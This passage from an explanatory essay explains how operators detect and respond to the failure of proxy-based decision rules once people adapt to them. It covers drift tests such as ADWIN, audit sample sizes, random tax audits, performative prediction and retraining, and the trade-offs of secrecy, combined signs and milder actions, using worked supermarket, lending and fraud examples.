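3. Add the average similarity within the launch batch to the average within this week's batch, then subtract twice the average similarity between the batches.
4. Shuffle all the customers together, split them at random into two batches and repeat step 3, perhaps 1,000 times.
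5. Raise the alarm if the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

With this simple score, step 3 gives 2 × (p − q)², where p and q are the shares of the two batches with the type of bag being compared. The result is 0.08 for carrier bags, far more than chance would produce in batches of 1,000, and 0.000002 for rucksacks. In practice, analysts use a similarity score that covers hundreds of features.

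The test misses the swap that ruined the rule, because honest customers took up rucksacks about as fast as thieves gave them up.

### A test on errors

If labels arrive quickly, the operator can watch the error rate instead. A popular method is ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. The shop would record a 1 for each stopped customer who turned out to be honest and a 0 for each thief. ADWIN keeps a run of recent results, called the window. Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues, in *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing*, explain what it does with each new result:

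1. Add the result to the window.
2. Try each way of cutting the window into an older and a newer part, and compare the averages of the two parts.
3. If the averages differ by too much at any cut, report a change and drop the oldest results.
4. Repeat until no cut shows a difference.

The window therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change. In the basic version, a difference is too large if it exceeds

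√( ln(4n / δ) / 2m ),

where n is the number of results in the window and δ is a sensitivity setting, such as 0.05. The number m depends on the sizes of the two parts, n0 and n1, through 1/m = 1/n0 + 1/n1.

At launch, 32% of the guard's stops were mistaken. If the window holds the 590 results from that week and the share of mistakes then jumps to 66%, ADWIN would detect the change after about 50 more stops, which is less than a day's worth. Detecting a rise from 32% to 40% would take nearly 2,000 results on each side of the change. ADWIN requires a wide gap because it compares so many cuts so often, although the versions in common use apply a less strict formula.

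ADWIN misses the extra thieves who walk out without rucksacks, because its window contains only people the guard stopped. It can also raise an alarm when theft falls. If 200 thieves with rucksacks give up stealing, the share of mistaken stops rises from 32% to 49%. Persona withdrew a working fraud model after something similar happened.

### Why harmless changes set off alarms

In a very large sample, a trivial difference can be statistically significant. With 10,000 visitors a week, a drop from 5.9% to 5.8% in the share with rucksacks is well within chance. In a chain with a million visitors a week, the same drop is about three standard errors, and a test at the 5% level would flag it. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of one feature in two batches, on models that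 predicted sales. Every test it reported was highly significant, but none of the differences mattered in practice.

Small samples cause trouble too. Many banks use the *population stability index*, which sorts a feature into bands, often ten, and adds up

(q − p) × ln(q / p)

over the bands, where p is a band's old share of cases and q its new share. The usual alarm level is 0.2. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew daily batches from census data that never changed, so every alarm was false. With 50 cases a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 100 cases it did so on 29 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 on none. Chance alone gives an index of about 0.18 with ten bands and 50 cases, so across several features one is almost bound to pass 0.2. The KS test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size. MMD was just as quiet, but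 it also missed nearly all the real changes that Singh introduced.

Testing more features raises the chance of a false alarm. An operator who tests 14 independent features every day at the 5% significance level has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm each day.

Most of these tests also assume that cases arrive in no particular order, but real cases resemble their neighbours in time. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set the tests' alarm levels on shuffled data and ran the tests on electricity and airline data in their real order. Between 68% and 99% of the runs raised a false alarm. Resetting the levels on data in the real order removed the false alarms but left the tests almost unable to detect a deliberately planted fault.

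Another approach is to ignore changes that do no harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that raises an alarm only when a model's errors rise too far above their normal level, and that limits the rate of false alarms. The operator needs a way to estimate those errors, which a test on features alone does not provide.

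### Trials on fraud and malware

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested feature monitors on 590,540 online purchases from a six-month period, 3.5% of them fraudulent. When the study added random noise to three of the 52 features, the feature monitor immediately rose to its maximum reading. The monitor had correctly detected a change in the features, but that change hardly affected fraud detection. The fraud model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.179 that month, compared with 0.178 without the noise.

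The study then left the features unchanged and relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate had fallen to 0.2%. The monitors' readings did not change, which was certain in advance because they use only features. Still, the test fairly represents what happens when fraudsters manage to look like ordinary customers.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) repeated the exercise on 1.37 million consumer loans made over 11 years. Ordinary change alone pushed the combined alarm score to its maximum in the later years, so an alarm that kept comparing new loans with the earliest ones would have stayed on.

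The broadest comparison is *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 methods on seven real data streams with planted changes. A method that monitors only features ranked first on every stream when the researchers suddenly rearranged the features, but averaged 13th when they swapped the labels. ADWIN mostly ranked in the middle. Gradual changes were harder to detect than sudden ones, which is a problem for an operator whose rule becomes known by word of mouth. The methods would probably do worse in practice, because the researchers assumed that labels arrive immediately and shuffled the data before planting the changes.

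Alarms can still help in deciding when to retrain a model. Berruz Chungata and colleagues trained models to tell one family of Android malware from another, using 23,190 samples from 2005 to 2020. A neural network was right 82% of the time without retraining, 97% when retrained on every batch of 50 samples, and 95% when retrained only after an alarm, which took 58% fewer retrainings. These figures are a best case because the researchers tuned their models on the test data. The task also differs from telling malware from harmless apps.

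An alarm can be correct even when no one is evading the rule. *LAMDA* (2025), another collection of Android malware, attributes change in such data mainly to adaptation by malware authors, but also to new habits among app developers and updates to Android.

### How many cases to audit

An audit of randomly chosen cases avoids most of these problems, and it can be fairly small. Suppose the shop wants to detect a fall in precision from 68% to 60%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall (80% power). NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of cases:

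N = ( (1.645 × √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.842 × √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0) )²

Here p0 is the old rate and p1 the new one, while 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For precision this gives

N = ( (1.645 × 0.466 + 0.842 × 0.490) / 0.08 )² ≈ 218.

The same formula shows how many unflagged customers the shop must check to notice that the share of thieves among them has risen from 1.1% to 3.2%.

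| | Flagged customers | Unflagged customers |
|---|---|---|
| Change to detect | 68% to 60% thieves | 1.1% to 3.2% thieves |
| Cases needed | 218 | 223 |
| Cases needed with NIST's correction for whole numbers | 230 | 270 |
| Thieves expected among 220, before and after | 150 and 132 | 2.3 and 7 |
| Alarm if 220 cases include | 137 thieves or fewer | 6 thieves or more |

The formula is less reliable for rare events. By an exact calculation, the audit of 220 unflagged customers has only about a 70% chance of detecting the rise. Auditing 300 customers, with an alarm triggered by finding seven thieves, raises the chance to about 84%. The collapse in the example, from 68% to 34%, is so large that checking about a dozen flagged customers would usually reveal it.

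These sizes assume that the shop picks people at random, that the checks are always right, that thieves do not come in groups, and that the shop knows the launch rate exactly. If the 68% came from an earlier audit, the shop would need about 440 flagged customers in each audit. The 5% false alarm rate applies to a single audit, so a shop that ran one every week would get two or three false alarms a year.

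The guard already searches everyone he stops, so auditing flagged customers requires no extra searches. To check unflagged customers, the shop has to search more than 200 people a week it has no reason to suspect, or review camera footage of them.

### Random tax audits

The IRS has run a programme of this kind, the National Research Program, since the early 2000s. Most IRS audits target returns that look suspicious, but this programme picks returns at random. It began with about 46,000 individual returns for 2001 and later moved to smaller annual samples. The IRS samples some groups more heavily than others and weights the results to represent all taxpayers, much as Stripe weights the blocked payments it releases.

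The random audits showed that people fail to report about 1% of wages, which employers also report to the IRS, but more than half of the income that nobody else reports, such as a sole trader's cash sales. Targeted audits cannot produce such figures because they provide little information about the returns that nobody thought worth checking. The IRS also uses the random audit results to update the formulas that select returns for ordinary audits.

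The main drawbacks of random audits are the time they take examiners and the burden they put on honest taxpayers. The IRS used to check the selected returns line by line, but it cancelled the last planned round in 1995 after objections to the programme's cost and intrusiveness. It now settles some cases from records it already holds. Random audits still miss income that examiners cannot find, so the IRS adjusts its estimates upwards.

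### Signs that people are adapting

People who adapt to a numerical threshold often end up just on the favourable side of it. This *bunching* is visible without labels. Suppose 500 people score within one point below a welfare cut-off and 300 within one point above it. If nobody were manipulating scores, each of the 800 would be about equally likely to fall on either side, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 55. The gap of 200 is strong evidence that someone is manipulating them.

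The operator still has to rule out innocent causes of bunching. People like round numbers, and a shop's insurance may have the same limit as the reporting rule. The operator can check whether the same bunching appears in data from before the rule existed, or in data that don't affect the decision. Colombian scores had no clear break at 47 before officials learned the formula, and independent surveys had none afterwards. Bunching also doesn't show who is adapting. Most of the bank customers whose money the IRS seized for staying below $10,000 had earned it lawfully. Looking for bunching doesn't work for a yes-or-no feature, such as carrying a rucksack, because it has no threshold.

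When people replace one sign with another, an operator can look for the replacement. For example, a platform can check which unfamiliar words are spreading among accounts that used to post a banned word. Similarly, the shop's audit of unflagged customers would show what the 300 missed thieves carry instead of rucksacks.

Complaints often arrive before any label, because people who are wrongly flagged know it at once. In the shop, complaints would probably rise as the guard searched more honest customers. They are worth counting by group as well as in total. In a simulated fraud system in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), wrongful refusals moved from some groups of customers to others, while neither the overall refusal rate nor the losses from fraud triggered an alarm. But complaints are a poor measure of how often a rule is wrong, because guilty people also complain,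 frightened people keep quiet, and thieves the guard misses have no reason to complain.

### When the truth arrives late or never

Solozobov puts the wait for reliable labels at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested the effect of label delays in a simulation based on mental-health data. A model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the feature monitors gave a reliable signal. An alarm based on precision went off soon after the decline began if labels were instant, and several steps later if they took a week. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental health, the alarm did not go off before the simulation ended.

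Until true outcomes arrive, some companies estimate precision from the model's own confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that these estimates tend to be too optimistic just when the link between features and truth has changed. A shop that assigned every rucksack a 68% chance of theft would keep estimating its precision at 68%, even if the actual theft rate changed. Comparing two models built on different features is somewhat better, because growing disagreement suggests at least one of them has deteriorated, but it gives no warning if both fail together. The most reliable option is to pay to check a small random sample quickly, for example by phoning cardholders instead of waiting for them to dispute a charge.

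If no one ever learns the truth about individual cases, a total may still be available, such as the shop's count of missing stock. If the guard catches fewer thieves and losses also fall, theft has probably declined, but steady losses suggest thieves have learned to avoid him. Cocaine prices and seizures provided a similar check on the boat strikes, which destroy most of the evidence about each boat. Totals change slowly and for many other reasons, so they can reveal a large failure but not a modest one.

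Audits after the fact are least acceptable when a mistake cannot be undone. If each flag led to a lethal strike, an operator who waited for 220 results to detect a drop in precision from 68% to 60% would have hit about 88 wrong targets. The operator can instead apply the rule on paper and investigate the flagged cases before acting on any of them. This measures precision at launch but not after people adapt, since they have little reason to adapt to a rule that is not yet in force. To notice whether the proxy later stops working, the operator has to keep investigating a random share of flagged cases by means that do no lasting harm, as the Coast Guard does when it boards a boat.

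## What to do once a proxy has failed

When an audit shows that precision has fallen, the operator has to decide whether to keep acting on the flags. Even a weak proxy can be worth using if mistakes do little harm.

### When a flag still justifies action

Suppose acting on a correct flag gains b and acting on a wrong one costs h. With precision p, the average flag is worth

p × b − (1 − p) × h,

which is positive only if

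p > h / (b + h).

If catching a thief benefits the supermarket as much as a needless search harms it, searches are worthwhile only when the guard's precision is above 50%. It was 68% at launch and 34% after people changed what they carried. If a needless search does three times as much harm as catching a thief does good, the threshold is 75%, and the rule never met it. At 34% precision, searches are worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a thief is almost twice the harm of a needless search.

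The operator usually chooses h, but other people often bear it. A manager who counts recovered goods and ignores the embarrassment of honest customers in effect sets h to zero, and will never see a reason to stop.

The formula also leaves out deterrence. In the version of the example where 200 thieves gave up stealing, precision was 51%, so with equal stakes the searches did barely more good than harm. But the rule also prevented 200 thefts a week.

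### Retraining and feedback

The usual response to a failed proxy is to collect new cases, fit the rule to them and put it back into use. People then react to the new rule, and the operator may have to retrain again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this chase ends. They call a rule *performatively stable* if it is the best rule for the data that it produces itself, so that retraining would not change it. They prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable rule if

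ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the operator changes the rule's settings by one unit. The loss is the operator's measure of error, and γ is its curvature, or how sharply it rises as the settings move away from the best ones. β measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the data shift. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most εβ/γ, so retraining settles on that rule if εβ/γ is below 1, meaning people's response is weak enough relative to the curvature.

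An example from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how this works. A video site predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions, so people watch those for longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for one video

average minutes watched = 10 + k × the site's last prediction.

The 10 minutes reflect the video's quality, and k, the strength of the feedback, equals εβ/γ here. At each retraining, the site uses the latest average as its new prediction.

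| Round | Prediction if k = 0.5 | Gap from stable value (20) | Prediction if k = 1.2 | Gap from stable value (−50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 22 | 72 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 36.4 | 86.4 |

With weak feedback, the gap halves each round and the prediction approaches 20 minutes, but with strong feedback the gap grows by a fifth each round. The only stable prediction in that case would be −50 minutes, which is impossible, and retraining moves the prediction further away from it.

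Retraining can also cycle forever. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the setting alternates between 0 and 1, although the best setting is ½. A guard could get stuck in a similar cycle if he searched rucksacks until thieves switched to large coats, then searched coats until they switched back.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, using the real credit records of 18,357 people and letting the simulated borrowers change three of their ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly, but failed to settle when they responded strongly. The responses were simulated, so the test does not show which case real borrowers resemble.

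Hardt has since found that retraining can settle even when feedback is strong. The operator adds a penalty that pulls every prediction towards zero, and part of the outcome must not depend on the model, like the 10 minutes due to quality. In the example with k = 1.2, if the penalty divides each new prediction by 2.4, the gap halves again and the prediction settles at 8.3 minutes. People then watch for 20 minutes, so the prediction is much too low, but it still ranks videos correctly if the feedback is equally strong for all of them. This method can't fix a proxy that has lost all connection to the target category, because no independent signal is left.

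### Why a stable rule can be a bad one

Suppose a bank expects 20% of a group of borrowers to default and charges them an interest rate so high that 20% do. Its data match the prediction, so retraining the model on them doesn't change the prediction. Perhaps only 5% would have defaulted at a lower rate, but the bank has no data on that because it never offered one.

Retraining can even lead to the worst rule available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the operator chooses a setting θ and the data then settle at ε × θ. The table applies the paper's formula with ε = 0.8 and β = γ = 1, so retraining is guaranteed to converge. A lower loss is better.

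| Setting in use | Actual loss | Setting after retraining | Loss that retraining promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.80 | −0.32 |
| 0.80 | −0.19 | 0.64 | −0.20 |
| 0.64 | −0.12 | 0.51 | −0.13 |
| 0 (stable) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each retraining appears to improve the rule slightly on the current data, but the data then change as people adapt, and the loss ends up higher than before. This repeats until the rule settles at zero, the setting with the highest loss.

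An operator can easily check that a rule is stable by retraining on current data and seeing whether the new rule does better. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review with the same main title as the original paper, compares stable rules to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to show a rule is the best one, an operator would have to compare it with every other rule on the data each would produce.

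When people react weakly, a stable rule is usually close to the best one. When they react strongly, Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how people respond before choosing a rule, as researchers in Kenya did by paying people to change their phone use. This is difficult because it requires trying out different rules on people. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) finds a general trade-off between how much a model affects the data and how much its operator can learn from it.

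### When more data do not help

A cautious operator might ask for a *prediction set* instead of a single prediction. This is a list of outcomes that should include the true one in, say, 90% of cases. For a loan, the set could be "repays", "defaults" or both. A set with both always includes the true outcome, but it doesn't help the operator decide whether to lend.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies whether prediction sets can be reliable once retraining has settled. In the paper, L is how much the data change relative to a change in the rule. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee sets that are both reliable and useful in every situation with that L, however large the sample. If L is below 1, the operator needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as without feedback, or 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9.

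The proof compares two imaginary populations that respond almost identically to any rule the operator tries. Small differences build up through repeated retraining until nearly everyone repays in one population and nearly everyone defaults in the other. The operator needs to know which population it faces, but the two produce data too similar to tell them apart.

This is a worst-case result, so an operator with L above 1 may still get useful predictions, but without a guarantee. Features that people can change easily make L large. In the researchers' lending example, L also depends on how much a loan affects repayment and how many applicants are close to the cut-off. They advise operators with a high L to limit how strongly predictions affect decisions instead of collecting more data.

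### Who pays while the operator learns

Retraining relies on mistakes the rule has already made. Suppose a failed rule makes 80 more mistakes a month than the stable rule would. If monthly retraining halves this excess, the extra mistakes total 80 + 40 + 20 + …, or 160. If each retraining removes only a tenth of the excess, the total is 800.

A card company makes a mistake when it refuses a genuine purchase or lets a fraud through. It eventually learns of the missed frauds through disputes, and it can repair most of the damage with money.

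If each flag leads to a lethal strike, 160 extra mistakes kill at least 160 people outside the target category. Compensation can't undo those deaths, and improving the rule doesn't help the people already killed. The attacker may not even learn from the mistakes. If officials count the dead as combatants by default, the mistakes never appear in the data, and the rule could look stable from the first round.

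Loans fall in between. The bank sees defaults and loses money on them, but when it refuses a good applicant, the applicant is harmed and the bank never finds out. The loss in these theories measures the operator's errors, so a rule can be optimal for the operator and still seriously harm the people it judges.

### Features that are hard to fake

Another response is to rely on features that people cannot easily change, as the robust formula in Kenya did with some success. A government can also deter evasion by punishing it, as the United States tried to do by criminalising split cash deposits, though most of the money it then seized was lawful.

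Using features that cause the outcome, such as income in the earlier loan example, also rewards real improvement. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give the example of car safety features, which lower both the insurance premium and the real risk.

Effects are also safe features if people cannot manipulate them. For example, theft can cause a security tag to sound at the door. If thieves cannot tamper with the tags, the alarm remains a good sign of theft however much they want to avoid setting it off. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for two common kinds of goal people might have, adding effects that people cannot manipulate gives predictions at least as good as using causes alone.

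The main objection to a rule that uses only causes of the outcome is that it discards other useful information. Góis and colleagues split the error after people adapt into a part due to unreliable links between features and the outcome, and a part due to unused features. Dropping the unreliable features therefore reduces the total error only if people change them so much that keeping them would add more error than losing their information. The operator also has to know what causes the outcome, which can be hard to observe, as when a guard at the door can't see why someone steals.

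People may also change a cause of the outcome only while someone is watching. Kühne and colleagues cite research on insurers that monitored customers' driving for a limited time to set their premiums. Customers drove differently during that time, which made the predictions worse.

### Secrecy and explanation

Operators often hide a rule so that people cannot adapt to it. The 2016 paper that introduced strategic classification warned that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. In Germany, campaigners asked people to donate their credit records to help reconstruct the credit bureau SCHUFA's secret formula. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) simulates people who occasionally test a hidden rule and update their beliefs. If they can eventually identify the rule, accuracy should end up the same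 as under full disclosure.

Secrecy can also harm the operator. The earlier lender wants to accept everyone with a natural value of 5 or more, and sets its cut-off at 7 because applicants can raise their value by up to 2. If applicants know the cut-off, the lender makes no mistakes. If it hides the cut-off and they guess 6.5, good applicants who start below 6.5 raise their value only to 6.5, and those between 6.5 and 7 see no reason to raise theirs. The lender then rejects every good applicant who starts below 7, because their guess was half a point too low.

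*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the extra error from hiding a rule the "price of opacity". It shows that this error can be large even when people's guesses about the rule are nearly right, because people gather just past where they think the cutoff is. In an experiment with loan data, secrecy did the most harm to applicants with few social connections, who had fewer people to learn from. The extra error can also be negative, meaning that secrecy makes the rule more accurate.

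The problem may be worse if the rule keeps changing. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who can see only past rules, such as last year's university admission scores, and respond to a weighted average of them. In the worst case, someone with a long memory of old rules can cause the operator to make many times more mistakes than it would if it published the current rule. Similarly, *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that an operator that picks its rule at random can do better by revealing its choice, because it can then predict how people will respond.

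These results are theoretical, and most assume that people respond as well as their information allows. In the Kenyan experiment, by contrast, disclosure made both formulas less accurate. But participants had little time to discover the rule on their own, so the experiment is better evidence of secrecy's short-term value than of its long-term value.

Secrecy also conflicts with people's right to know why an operator has refused them. European Union data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of significant automated decisions, and American lenders must give their main reasons for refusing credit. Without an explanation, an applicant can't tell whether the refusal was based on an error, such as someone else's debt recorded under the applicant's name.

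Partial disclosure may ease this conflict. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) show that an operator can sometimes do best by telling people something true but incomplete about its rule. They give the example of a technology firm that tells applicants which subjects its interview will cover.

Suppose the interview will cover one of five topics, and getting the job is worth 1 to each applicant. On the same scale, the effort of preparing a topic is 0.3 for a good programmer and 0.75 for a weak one, and nobody passes without preparing.

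| What the firm reveals | Cost for a good programmer to prepare every possible topic | Cost for a weak programmer | Who prepares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 3.75 | Nobody |
| Two possible topics | 0.6 | 1.5 | Good programmers |
| The exact topic | 0.3 | 0.75 | Everyone |

Naming two topics works best because it makes preparation worthwhile only for good programmers. The advantage disappears if weak applicants can prepare just as easily. Finding the best amount to reveal is computationally intractable in general, though Cohen and colleagues give an efficient method for when people consider every possible rule equally likely.

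A lender could tell refused applicants which factors counted against them without publishing the exact weights. Applicants could then correct a wrong record, but they couldn't check the calculation. They could also pool their explanations and gradually work out the formula.

### Combining signs

A failed proxy can still be useful alongside another sign. After the changes in the supermarket, 40% of thieves and 4% of other customers carry a large rucksack. Suppose the security alarm sounds for 60% of thieves and, by mistake, for 2% of other customers. If the two signs are independent within each group, the guard has these options:

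| The guard stops customers with | Thieves stopped | Others stopped | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rucksack | 200 | 380 | 34% | 40% |
| Both signs | 120 | 8 | 94% | 24% |
| Either sign | 380 | 562 | 40% | 76% |

Requiring both signs raises precision well above even the strict 75% line, but most thieves get away. Stopping customers who show either sign catches most thieves but leads to many more needless searches.

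These figures depend heavily on the two signs being independent. If all 190 honest customers who set off the alarm also had rucksacks, perhaps because they were cyclists carrying metal locks, requiring both signs would give a precision of only 39%. An operator should measure the combination's precision directly instead of calculating it from each sign separately. It should also check whether people can avoid both signs with a single change. For example, someone tracked through two kinds of phone data can avoid both by switching phones.

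### Milder actions

An operator can also keep the proxy but use it to trigger a milder action. Suppose catching a thief through a search is worth £20 and searching an honest customer costs £60. Searches then break even when 75% of flagged customers are thieves. If the guard only asks to see a receipt, a mistake might cost £2, and a correct flag might be worth only £10 because some thieves will talk their way past him. The break-even precision falls to 2 / 12, or 17%. At 34% precision, a week of searches loses £18,800, while a week of receipt checks gains £1,240.

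A bank can similarly delay a payment or phone the customer, and block the payment only when the evidence is strongest. Milder actions are one way to follow Mahrous and Di Pietro's advice to limit how strongly predictions affect decisions. They also give people less reason to evade, since people lose less by being flagged.

However, a delay is serious for someone whose rent is due. Operators may also use quick checks much more freely, because a 17% threshold allows almost five mistakes for each correct flag. If the same people are stopped every week, the harm to them goes beyond the few seconds each check takes. And a check helps only if it can reveal a mistake, unlike the 20-second reviews that one officer described in Gaza.

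### Expiry dates and withdrawal

Rules tend to stay in force because nobody has to decide to keep them. A rule with an expiry date ends unless someone argues for renewing it. If precision starts at 68% and falls by two points a month, it reaches the 50% line after nine months. A six-month limit would force a decision before then, provided an audit can produce enough labels in time.

The American cash-reporting rule has no expiry date to force Congress or the Treasury to reconsider its threshold. FinCEN's border orders do expire, but the agency has renewed them twice, so a deadline does not guarantee a serious review. A deadline helps more if the operator states in advance what precision would justify renewal and lets someone else run the audit. An expiry date can also end a useful rule by accident, and people who know the date can wait for it.

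If no action on the flags does enough good to justify it, the operator should withdraw the rule, unless the rule deters enough harm to be worth keeping. Persona made the mistake of withdrawing a rule that was working as a deterrent. To avoid this, a supermarket chain could stop the searches in a random half of its branches and compare stock losses with the other half. If losses are the same in both halves, the searches were not preventing much theft.

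Once the shop stops the rucksack searches, the proxy may start to work again, because thieves no longer have a reason to leave their rucksacks at home. If the shop noticed this in camera footage and brought the searches back, the rule would probably fail faster the second time, because the thieves have already learned how to avoid it.
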